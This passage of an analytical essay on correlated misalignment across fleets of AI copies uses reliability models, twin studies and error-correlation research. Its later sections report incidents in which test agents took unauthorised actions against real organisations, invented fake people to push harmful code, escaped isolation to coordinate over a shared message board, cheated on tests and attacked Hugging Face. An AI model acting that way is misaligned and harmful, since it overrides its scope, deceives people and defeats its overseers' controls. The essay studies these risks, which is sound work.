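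Nuclear regulators now mostly use more detailed models, because real shared causes rarely disable every component. The alpha-factor model assigns a share of failure events to each possible number of failed components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates these shares from plant records. For one kind of motor-driven pump failure, about 1.1% of failure events disable two pumps together. The share is 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as a fire or debris in the water. The records contain 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues count only 69 of them as complete.

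If shared causes in a fleet of AIs behave in the same way, the beta-factor model exaggerates the chance that all the copies turn and underestimates the chance that several hundred do. A flaw in the reward code might corrupt the copies that collect debts but not the ones that schedule surgeries. We can't tell from the plant records how often this would happen, because they cover small groups of pumps, valves and generators. Ma and colleagues report that even for digital control systems, work on estimating common-cause figures from operating records isn't finished. They also report that common-cause events have become rarer, from 164 in the five years to 2001 to 13 in the four years to 2020, which leaves less data for estimating them, and this problem would be worse for AI.

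### The same correlation, very different risks

In the beta-factor model, the correlation between two copies is almost exactly β when p is small. With β = 0.01, the fleet therefore matches the beta-binomial fleet in the table in N, p and correlation, but the two carry quite different risks. A third fleet with the same average correlation consists of 100 teams of 100 copies. Each team turns as a whole or not at all, independently of the others.

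| How the correlation of 0.01 arises | At least 1 | At least 10 | At least 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole fleet shares a rate that varies (beta-binomial) | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.000003% |
| A shared cause strikes every copy (beta-factor) | 63% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Teams of 100 turn together | 1.0% | 1.0% | effectively zero |

All three fleets have one expected dangerous copy a year. An owner worried about ten dangerous copies would find the first fleet more than 10,000 times as risky as the second, but an owner worried about 1,000 would prefer the first. A low average correlation between pairs of copies is therefore not enough to show that a fleet is safe, because the size of the groups that become dangerous together matters as much.

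Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point with three agents that each succeed 60% of the time. They construct two cases in which each pair of agents succeeds together at the same rate in both cases, but all three succeed together 39% of the time in one and 33% in the other. A developer who had measured each agent and each pair perfectly couldn't tell which case was real. They also prove that fitting a standard model of dependence doesn't solve this problem. If the model is wrong, more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer, until it almost certainly excludes the right one.

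The cautious alternative is to assume nothing about whether copies fail together, but the resulting limits, though sound, are often too wide to be useful. For the example fleet, the chance of at least one dangerous copy could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such limits by measuring larger combinations. For a chain of four agents, adding data on how often three of them succeed together shrank the range of possible success rates by 86%. This is practical for agents that fail often, but if a dangerous copy appears about once a year in a fleet of 10,000, researchers would wait a very long time to learn how often three appear together.

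The 1.9% in the first table therefore illustrates what a weak correlation can do. It is a poor basis for estimating what a real fleet would do, unless there is reason to think the copies share a rate that varies in just that way.

### Not knowing p

The developer's uncertainty about p is another source of correlation, even if no shared event ever affects the copies. Suppose the copies are independent, and she is 99% sure that the training worked and p is practically zero. She thinks there is a 1% chance of an undetected flaw that gives each copy a one-in-100 chance of becoming dangerous within the year. Her average p is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the same as before.

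If she puts this average into the formula for independent copies, she gets a 63% chance of at least one dangerous copy. The correct answer is 1%, the chance that the training failed, because there are about 100 dangerous copies if it failed and none if it worked. The chance of at least ten is also 1%, but the formula gives one in nine million. Not knowing p makes at least one dangerous copy much less likely and at least ten much more likely, just as correlation does.

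From her point of view, it is correlation. Finding one dangerous copy would tell her that the flaw exists, and she should then raise her estimate for every other copy from 0.01% to 1%. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) uses the same structure for borrowers who may fail to repay their loans. The borrowers' defaults are independent once their shared default probability Q is known, and the chance that any two both default is the average of Q². The definition of correlation then gives:

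ρ = (variance of Q) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the average of Q. For the developer's two possibilities, this comes to 0.0099, almost the same as the 0.01 in the earlier examples. If she knew p exactly, the variance would be zero and so would the correlation.

The same mathematics describes a rate that varies and a rate that is fixed but unknown. Hisakado and colleagues cite Bruno de Finetti's theorem that any endless series of yes-or-no events whose order doesn't matter is equivalent to independent events with a shared, uncertain probability. The beta-binomial model could therefore equally describe a fleet with a fixed p, where the owner's uncertainty about p follows a beta distribution.

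In practice, though, testing can reduce uncertainty about a flaw the copies already share, but it can't rule out a shared cause that hasn't happened yet, such as a bad software update next spring. If the developer runs 500 test copies for a year and all stay safe, the 1% chance of a flaw falls to about one in 15,000, because a flawed system would pass that test less than 1% of the time. This takes far less testing than the 3 million trials needed to show that p is below one in a million, because the flaw, if it exists, would cause failures far more often than that.

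If p is fixed but unknown, the chance of ever seeing a dangerous copy is still 1% after ten years with a fresh fleet each year, although a flawed system would by then have produced about 1,000 of them. If p were instead drawn at random each year, with a 1% chance of a bad value, the chance of at least one bad year in ten would be almost 10%.

The expected number of dangerous copies is Np only if p is the average of all the values the developer thinks possible, weighted by their probability. That average may be much higher than the value she thinks most likely. If she is 90% sure that p is one in a million but allows a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, her average is about 11 in a million. The expected number in a fleet of 10,000 is then 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the most likely value, and nearly all of the 0.11 comes from the case she considers improbable.

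### What the diversity argument assumes about p

The argument that diversity limits risk is a form of the argument for redundancy, which is easy to overstate. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, analyse groups of agents that decide by majority vote. If 15 agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the formula they use puts the majority's error rate at 0.8% at most. As the correlation between errors approaches 1, the group's error rate approaches the 10% of a single agent. They also trained small classifiers on 100 examples each and varied how many examples the classifiers shared. The more the training data overlapped, the less voting helped, and with identical data a group did no better than one classifier.

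Tian and colleagues support the diversity argument because copies with different experience are better at checking one another. But they add that independent errors don't help if too many of the agents pursue the wrong goals.

In the diversity argument, a varied fleet differs from a uniform one only in how correlated its failures are. The tables above likewise hold p at 0.0001 while the correlation changes. But whatever makes copies differ may also change p. Sending copies into a wider range of jobs puts some of them in jobs that reward deceit. If a developer gives copies a hundred different sets of values, the same testing budget leaves a hundredth as much for each set. Diversity could also lower p, for example by replacing a bad common influence with many harmless ones. The argument therefore depends on two separate claims, that diversity spreads failures out and that it leaves p unchanged.

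How far p can rise before it cancels the benefit of independence depends on k. Take k = 10 and the beta-binomial fleet, which has a 1.9% chance of reaching that threshold. If a change made the copies fully independent, the chance of at least ten dangerous copies would stay below 1.9% until p reached about 4.6 times its old value. The fleet would then contain 4.6 dangerous copies on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99%, up from 4.5% in the beta-binomial fleet.

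When k is large, p can rise much further before independence stops being an improvement. If a catastrophe takes 1,000 dangerous copies and the fleet starts out all-or-none, independence lowers the chance of one until p is nearly 900 times higher, at about 9%. At that point the two fleets are about equally likely to reach the threshold, but the independent fleet would have some 900 dangerous copies in an ordinary year, and they could do a lot of damage without reaching it. If k is 1, independence is worse even with p unchanged, because it raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.01% to 63%.

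## Which causes of value change hit one copy, and which hit all?

The calculations so far took the correlation between copies as given. In a real fleet, it would be low if most of the danger came from things that happen to one copy at a time, and high if most of it came from something all the copies share.

Most causes of value change involve both a trigger and a weakness that lets the trigger change a copy's values. Copies of one original start with the same weaknesses but encounter different triggers. A shared weakness therefore affects one copy if its trigger is rare, and thousands if its trigger is part of ordinary work.

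### Causes that begin with one copy

The most obvious cause of value change in a single copy is its job. While a company trains a model, it can choose the training tasks and remove any that reward bad behaviour. But once a copy that keeps learning goes to work, it trains on its customers' tasks, which nobody chose with its values in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats deployment as an extra phase of training whose objective is to do well at the job. It compares this to human work, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who sell or negotiate often get better at manipulating others. It also cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. A copy in that job would get better at concealment because its work required it.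 Tasks that last for weeks may add another pressure, since they reward planning towards a distant result.

Incentives like these can affect many copies at once, because a fleet of 10,000 copies wouldn't have 10,000 different jobs. If 1,000 copies collect debts for lenders who all judge them by the money recovered, all of them face the same pressure. The last section showed that the size of the groups that fail together can matter as much as the average correlation. An owner could start to estimate that size by counting the copies that work under the same incentives.

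A second local cause is a copy's reflection on its own goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This process can lead to concern for animals, which most people would welcome, or to killing everybody to end suffering, which nearly everyone would find atrocious.

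The same post on continual learning describes four things that could start such reflection:

- An agent's goals may conflict. If it can't be both helpful and honest in some case, it may settle the matter by ranking one above the other.
- Its developers may ask for reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that describes the values the company wants its models to have, says that Anthropic hopes Claude will reach values it still endorses after careful thought.
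- It may face a situation so new that people have no clear preferences about it, so it has to work out what they would want.
- Its picture of the world may change. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. An AI that values conscious welfare might similarly become convinced that consciousness, as people ordinarily think of it, doesn't exist, and would then need something else to value.

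A copy that keeps learning can store such conclusions and act on them for years.

Whether reflection counts as local depends on why a copy reaches its conclusion. Every copy has the first two triggers from the start, because all of them have the same conflicting goals and the same developers. If the conclusion follows from the starting values given enough thought, every copy will eventually reach it, though at different times. For example, if copies take two years on average, with the same chance of reaching it each day, about 4% would do so in the first month and 39% within the first year. Tests that gave the original only a day to think would almost certainly miss it. If the conclusion instead depends on which arguments a copy meets first, the copies will reach different conclusions. Herd leaves open which of these is right.

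The third local cause is a copy's chance experiences. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai discuss emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in many unrelated areas. In the original experiments, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on narrower material) to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. A copy at a careless software firm might get similar training by accident if its manager praises fast code and never checks it for security holes.

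In this case one firm triggers the change, but every copy in the fleet is vulnerable to it. Dung and Mai cite work that traces emergent misalignment to internal representations associated with "evil" personas, which the models had learned before the fine-tuning, so every copy would have them. If only one copy in a fleet of 10,000 worked for such a firm, only that copy would become dangerous, but if a popular programming tool rewarded the same habit, thousands could.

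One possible defence is to repeat a little character training, which aims to give a model stable values, on each copy every day before it resumes work. This might keep value changes with local causes from building up. But if the developer uses the same training material for every copy, a mistake in it would reach all of them within a day.

### Causes that reach every copy

If the original has bad values, so does every copy. Even with good values, identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude lists correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Every copy of a given model generation has the same weights, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Copies of a brain-like AGI would be this similar only at launch.

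The steering code, however, would stay the same in every copy, including its reward for pleasing the people in charge. Some bad news will displease people in almost any workplace, and a copy that hides it will sometimes get more reward than one that reports it. The hospital copy learned to admit delays early, but with the same code, a copy whose managers dislike hearing about delays could learn to hide them. All 10,000 copies have the flaw, but it does the most harm where hiding bad news is easy and rewarded. Similarly, most shared causes in the nuclear plant records disabled some of the components rather than all.

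A change to the reward code would reach the copies faster. If programmers doubled the reward for customer satisfaction one night, every copy would start learning from the new signal the next morning. Their values would take time to shift, and the copies with the most demanding customers would probably shift first. If several copies began to misbehave in the same way, the owner could check whether it started after the change.

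A failed alignment technique is another shared cause, because all the copies come from one original and depend on the same safety training. Dung and Mai start with a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time. Ten weaker techniques, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together only once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, they would fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures came from one condition that defeats all ten, they would fail together about 1% of the time, as often as the single technique.

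Dung and Mai find a lot of overlap between the cheapest techniques. They look at reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape the model's behaviour, a version that replaces those ratings with an AI's, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. All three could fail under any of these five conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
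- The system learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training has broad bad effects, as in emergent misalignment.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- The system applies its alignment training in dangerous ways when it meets new situations.

The three share these weaknesses largely because they depend on the same way of building models. Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. At least one of them avoids each failure mode in the analysis except the last in the list, which affects six of the seven techniques. Only Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals,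 avoids that one, and Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning about each technique, not by experiment, and call their analysis highly exploratory. They say where a technique could fail but don't estimate how often, so their results can't provide a correlation for the formulas. They also compare techniques, not copies. In a fleet, the number of copies affected would depend on which condition occurred. If a system learned to pretend during training, every copy would inherit this and be dangerous from the start. Emergent misalignment would affect only the copies whose work triggered it. Dangerous behaviour in new situations would fall between these cases, because every copy would generalise in the same way at first but only some would meet the situations that trigger it.

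World events could also affect many copies at once, because copies in different jobs read the same news. Suppose a philosopher publishes a persuasive argument that obedience to one's makers has no moral value, or the company announces that it will shut down the whole product line. Every copy could learn of it within a day. They would react differently, since a year of work has given them different beliefs, but their chances of changing would rise together. Some events would only reveal values that the copies already had. If someone published a way to break into most of the world's servers and 300 copies used it, those copies were probably dangerous already. The opportunity would increase the harm they did without changing p.

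Shared memory and messages can let something that changes one copy's values affect the others too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents that learn on the job will share memories or even weight updates, since it would be inefficient for each to learn everything separately. One copy's conclusion about its goals could then reach all the others. The paper cites an argument by Alex Mallen that some values are especially likely to spread this way, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to make later copies want the same thing, while a copy that only wants to finish today's work doesn't. An indirect form of this has already happened in chatbots, where some personas persuaded users to post text online that would bring out the same persona in other conversations. How much sharing raises the correlation between copies would depend on what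 the owner lets them share. For example, sharing facts about hospital forms is much less risky than sharing conclusions about the hospital's purpose.

### The dispute over equally aligned AIs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AIs will probably all be aligned with their developers' intentions to about the same degree, so aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist side by side. He also argued that misaligned copies would find it easy to act together, a claim that matters more for whether the other copies would stop a dangerous one or join it.

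His reasons are mostly economic. He expects training an advanced AI to cost far more than running it, so whoever trains one will run many copies and adapt them to different tasks. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access to that AI than to build their own. A government that distrusts a rival's AI may still want its own, but it will copy the method that has already worked if one training run costs a noticeable share of GDP. Later generations will tend to resemble earlier ones, because developers will reuse the same techniques or have the first AI help build its successor. Small and reckless groups will eventually be able to afford a system like the first one, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead.

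Most of these reasons explain why AIs will start out alike. Hubinger's conclusion also requires that a similar start leads to similar alignment, and his critics attacked this step. One replied that calling AIs homogeneous means little without saying in what respect. This critic expected AIs to share algorithms but to be fine-tuned on different data for different tasks, and thought that alignment depends heavily on the fine-tuning. The critic still expected most AIs to end up similarly aligned, because people would work to align them. Another critic predicted "homogeneous learning algorithms, heterogeneous trained models", reasoning that fine-tuning might turn a system into more or less a different one.

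Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every task its users need, fine-tuning only points it to a particular task and shouldn't change whether it is trying to do what they want. He also expected separate training runs to produce similar wrong goals, because training tends to favour simple or fast substitutes for what developers want, and would favour much the same ones each time.

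For copies that keep learning, the disagreement is about whether a year of work changes what they want. If it only teaches them which skills a job needs, Hubinger's conclusion applies almost unchanged, and the fleet is likely to be nearly all safe or nearly all dangerous. In Byrnes's model, however, experience also trains the Thought Assessors, and so changes what the system wants. Emergent misalignment also counts against Hubinger's conclusion, since narrow fine-tuning changed how models behaved far outside the task. That evidence is limited because the researchers deliberately chose bad training material, and a copy's ordinary work would be more mixed.

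Two copies can have very different experiences and still learn the same shortcut if one reward function favours it in both jobs. A copy that collects debts and a copy that works in a hospital might disagree about how to treat a frightened person, yet both learn that hiding their mistakes keeps managers happy. So a developer who found that the copies' knowledge and habits had diverged widely couldn't conclude that their worst values had diverged too.

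Different developers may also be less alike than Hubinger expects. The Manhattan Project developed two atomic bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work better, and developers who don't yet know how to align an AGI might hedge in the same way. This would make one company's AIs differ from another's, but it wouldn't make copies of a single AI differ.

### What identical twins suggest

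Identical twins are the closest human parallel to copies with separate experience, because they begin with almost the same genes and then live separate lives. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin studies covering more than 17,000 traits. They found an average correlation of 0.64 between identical twins and 0.34 between fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people.

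A meta-analysis by Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko, also from 2015, attributed about 40% of the differences in personality between people to genes. Identical twins' scores on personality questionnaires typically correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5, so they are still quite different despite sharing nearly all their genes and usually a home. Antisocial behaviour is closer to what matters here. In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of it and attributed 41% of the differences between people to genes, 16% to the environment siblings share, and 43% to everything else. Identical twins who grow up together share the first two, which implies a correlation of about 0.57. The 43% includes measurement error, so the real resemblance is probably somewhat higher.

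These figures describe traits that vary by degree, while the correlation ρ from the last section describes a yes-or-no event, a copy becoming dangerous, so the figures can't go straight into the earlier formulas. Geneticists' standard way to connect the two is the liability-threshold model. It assumes that everyone has a hidden tendency towards a condition, that these tendencies follow a bell curve, and that the condition appears only in people whose tendency passes a threshold. If one copy in 10,000 becomes dangerous, the threshold is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average.

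Suppose the tendencies of any two copies correlate at 0.57, as they do for twins. If one copy has passed the threshold, the chance that another has too is about 4%. That is 400 times the usual chance, but the second copy is still almost certainly safe. The yes-or-no correlation ρ is also about 0.04, far below 0.57, because the threshold is so extreme that a copy can resemble a dangerous one and still fall well short of the threshold. The table applies the model to the example fleet of 10,000 copies, assuming that every pair is equally alike. In every row, the expected number of dangerous copies is one.

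| Correlation between tendencies | Chance that a second copy is dangerous if the first is | Chance of at least 1 dangerous copy | Chance of at least 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 63% | effectively zero |
| 0.57 (as in twins) | 4% | 6% | 0.007% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 78% | 0.04% | 0.015% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If copies were only as alike as twins, the fleet would be about a tenth as likely to contain a dangerous copy as a fleet of independent copies. But its chance of containing at least 1,000 dangerous copies would be almost as high as if all the copies always became dangerous together. These estimates assume that the bell curve holds far out in its tail, where nobody could check it for twins or AIs.

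Copies should start out much more alike than twins, because they share everything the original learned before the company copied it, whereas each twin learns about the world from scratch. A closer human comparison would be two people who were the same person until the age of thirty and then took different jobs. Chance events in the womb also make twins differ at birth, while two copies of a saved file are identical. So the correlation between copies' tendencies would be 1 at launch and fall from there.

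The similarity between copies could eventually fall below the figure for twins. Most of the twins in these studies grew up in the same home, while the hospital copy and the debt-collecting copy would have less in common after launch. Human personality also becomes fairly stable in adulthood, whereas a brain-like AGI might go on changing for as long as it ran. We can't tell from the human data how long the copies would take to become less alike than twins, because no human twin has started life with an adult mind.

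Twin studies compare pairs from many families with different genes, but a fleet has only one original. The equivalent of the different families is the range of originals the company might have produced, given everything it knew when it launched the copies. A correlation of 0.9 between copies' tendencies would therefore mean that 90% of the variance in any copy's tendency came from uncertainty about the original, which the company could reduce by studying the original before copying it. The other 10% would come from each copy's own experience after launch, so the company would have to study the copies themselves.

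## Do copies of today's models misbehave singly or together?

The weights of today's language models normally stay fixed after training, so studying their copies can show how alike copies are at the start, but not how far they would diverge over a year of separate learning. Researchers have measured this initial similarity in several ways, and two incidents in July 2026 added evidence from agents that acted against real organisations.

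Two copies of a frozen model may misbehave together because they share a disposition, so the same situation tends to bring out the same behaviour in both. They may also coordinate by exchanging messages. If neither applies, each copy's misbehaviour is random variation. Counting how many copies misbehaved isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Asking the same question 30 times

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error repeats from run to run by asking one fixed model the same question at least 30 times. Suppose the right answer is A. A model that always answers B has bias, a consistent error, while a model that answers A in some runs and B or C in others has variance, which is scatter around its own average. The total error is bias squared plus variance, and they call the share that comes from variance error-incoherence.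 It runs from 0, when all mistakes are consistent, to 1, when no mistakes are.

For copies of one model, bias is a shared disposition and variance is random variation.

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which alone could have produced this pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its response changed in nearly every run.

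Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions, but less consistent mistakes on the hardest questions, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Even if that is right, copies need not fail independently. Suppose a model fails at random half the time on one task in five, and never fails on the others. Its overall failure rate is 10%, so if two copies failed independently, both would fail 1% of the time. But two copies given the same task both fail 5% of the time, because they face the hard tasks together. The correlation between their failures is 0.44, even though each copy's failures on any given task are random. If each copy draws its own task at random, the correlation disappears.

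The correlation between copies therefore depends on their tasks as well as on the copies themselves. Nearly all the published measurements were made on two agents doing the same task. Copies doing different tasks, such as scheduling surgeries and booking freight, should be less correlated than those measurements suggest, at least for ordinary mistakes.

### How often two agents are wrong together

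*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the much-quoted figure that agents make joint errors about 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The figure comes from a system of three agents that sorts records of computer-network traffic by how dangerous they are. None of the agents is a language model. One is a random forest, which pools the votes of 500 decision trees. Another copies the most common label among the five most similar past cases. The third compares their answers and decides which cases a human should check.

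On 82,332 records, the first two agents were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, 3.5 times as many, and the correlation between their errors was 0.61. Neither agent used the other's answers, so coordination can't explain this. The agents had different designs, but they learned from the same records and looked at the same 30 features of each one. The researchers conclude that "independence of method does not guarantee independence of failure". The two agents share a disposition that they acquired from shared data.

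The 3.5 shouldn't be carried over to a fleet of copies, because the ratio depends on how often each agent fails. When two agents are each wrong a fifth of the time, they can be wrong together at most about five times as often as independence predicts, which happens when they make all the same errors. If each copy had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming dangerous, the same correlation of 0.61 would make joint failures about 6,000 times as common as independence predicts. The correlation also varied with the task, and was 0.28 when McDonnell and colleagues repeated the experiment on hospital readmissions.

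Their system sent cases to a human when its two agents disagreed, a common way to catch errors, but the agents agreed in 57% of all its errors. When they disagreed, the system used the more severe of the two ratings. With this rule applied, the agents agreed in 91% of the remaining dangerous errors, those that rated a threat too low. A larger random forest was slightly more accurate, but it disagreed with its partner less often (13.8% of the time instead of 15.3%) and its errors were more correlated with its partner's, so disagreement became less useful for catching errors.

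Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one language-model agent handed work to another. Fixed rules decided whether each agent had succeeded, which avoided errors by an AI judge. In some missions, both agents were copies of the same model, Mistral Small. When at least one of these copies failed, both failed 90% of the time. The correlation between their failures was 0.92, and the odds that one failed were about 780 times as high if the other had failed.

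Some of this association would appear between any two agents, because they share the difficulty of the same mission and an agent that receives bad work may fail because of it. To find out how much the shared model added, the researchers replaced one agent with a different model. The association fell significantly, both in this arrangement and in two others they tested. They also kept one same-model pair unchanged in every version, and its association didn't differ significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so the replacement probably caused the fall. The experiment is good evidence that copies share a disposition to fail on the same missions.

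Choosing the second model from a different company gave no further reduction. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, summarises a study of more than 350 language models that fits this result. When two of those models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models had the most similar errors. Separately written versions of one program can also fail on the same inputs.

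All these studies count mistakes, but getting a sum wrong isn't dangerous in the sense used here. Copies could make highly correlated mistakes but have uncorrelated values, or the reverse. Evidence about harmful behaviour is much scarcer, and most of it comes from agents that misbehaved during testing.

### Ten bad runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took unauthorised actions on the open internet aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no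 resulting real-world harm.

The ten runs contained 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between models suggests that instances of Mythos 5 shared a disposition that the others mostly lacked. Even so, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs stayed within the limits. Chance and differences between the runs probably account for some of that. In some runs the testers had written the instructions wrongly, and the agent concluded that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. That mistake was a shared cause but not the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent broke the limits even though it had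 everything it needed to solve the task properly.

The 43 runs weren't independent. If they had been, nine bad ones would put the model's true rate between about 11% and 35%. AISI says that the 19 actions weren't separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, whose behaviour also reached other runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. So fewer than nine runs went wrong without help from another run, and the true rate is more uncertain than that range suggests.

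Shared disposition, chance, a faulty prompt that affected several runs, and a little coordination all contributed to the incident, but there were too few bad runs to tell how much each contributed. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so the rates don't apply to the versions that the public uses.

### The attack on Hugging Face

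Coordination had played a much larger part in an incident a few weeks earlier. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises with practice targets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a system they shared. Over the next few days, hundreds of them used these messages to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account of the incident. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

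About 700 agents joined the attack. Whether that is a large share depends on the group they are compared with.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the agents OpenAI launched | tens of thousands | at most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | over 90% |

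Most of the agents in the first row never found the board and had no opportunity to join, so the row doesn't show that 96% of them were safe. The last row is closer to a measure of disposition, because it covers agents that were already on the board when the attack started. But those agents had been reading one another's messages for hours and had already joined a collective effort to cheat on their tests.

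The 700 are therefore not independent cases. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in work on Hugging Face. Then one agent, which had also found the first working login details the day before, discovered a way to read files on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the discovery and posted it. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects, and participation rose above 90%. Without that discovery, the attack might have begun later or not at all, and the count could have been close to zero.

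Even a modest correlation between copies greatly reduces the evidence they provide. In the correlation model used earlier, N copies with correlation ρ give about as much information about the underlying rate as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent copies. If ρ were 0.1, the 1,200 agents on the board would count for about ten independent copies, and even at 0.01 they would count for only about 92. Nobody has measured the correlation in this incident, but it must be considerable among agents that pass each other tools and instructions.

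Shared disposition also played a part, as agents kept inventing the same things independently of the messages that carried the attack. On 26 June, an earlier group was leaving messages for one another in the same shared system, and OpenAI wiped those messages on 6 July. On 8 July, some agents set up a new board, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of it, started the one that the attackers used. METR also believes that two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes, a few hours apart. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain how readily they did so here.

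A fault in the benchmark also put many agents in the same position at the same time. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat instead, which led many of them to the board that connected them. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how that program worked.

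The investigators had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scoring program in 97 agents, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the messages gave them an opportunity to do something that already suited their purposes, not because another agent told them to. This is more or less what one would expect of copies with the same disposition and the same task.

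A few agents behaved differently. In its reasoning, one agent called the activity malicious, and it did not take part. Another avoided a step that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, but went on using its stolen access. METR found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what they did. The exceptions show some variation among instances of nearly the same system, which could have come from chance or from what each agent had read and done by then.

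A fairly simple experiment could have separated the agents' own disposition to misbehave from the effect of coordination. Researchers would run the same model on the same tasks with no way for agents to exchange messages, count how many tried to break into outside systems, then repeat the run with the message board restored. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it after the incident. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and they found a number of errors in its work. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted.

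The incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models mostly fail like industrial accidents. Hundreds of agents worked for days toward a common aim that nobody had given them. Their individual actions often made little sense, since they could have passed their tests by submitting the answers they had already worked out, but they consistently pursued the same aim. Hägele and colleagues studied single models working alone on questions with a known right answer, and found that combining several answers makes errors less scattered. Comparing notes for days may have a similar effect on agents, making a group more consistent than any of its members would be alone. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, measurements of isolated copies would underestimate how consistently connected copies could pursue a wrong aim.

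### Identical agents with separate memories

None of the studies above ran the experiment closest to the question of diverging copies. It would start several hundred agents from one saved state and let each build up its own memory over months of different work, with no contact between them. Researchers would regularly put all the agents through the same situations to see whether their choices grew apart.

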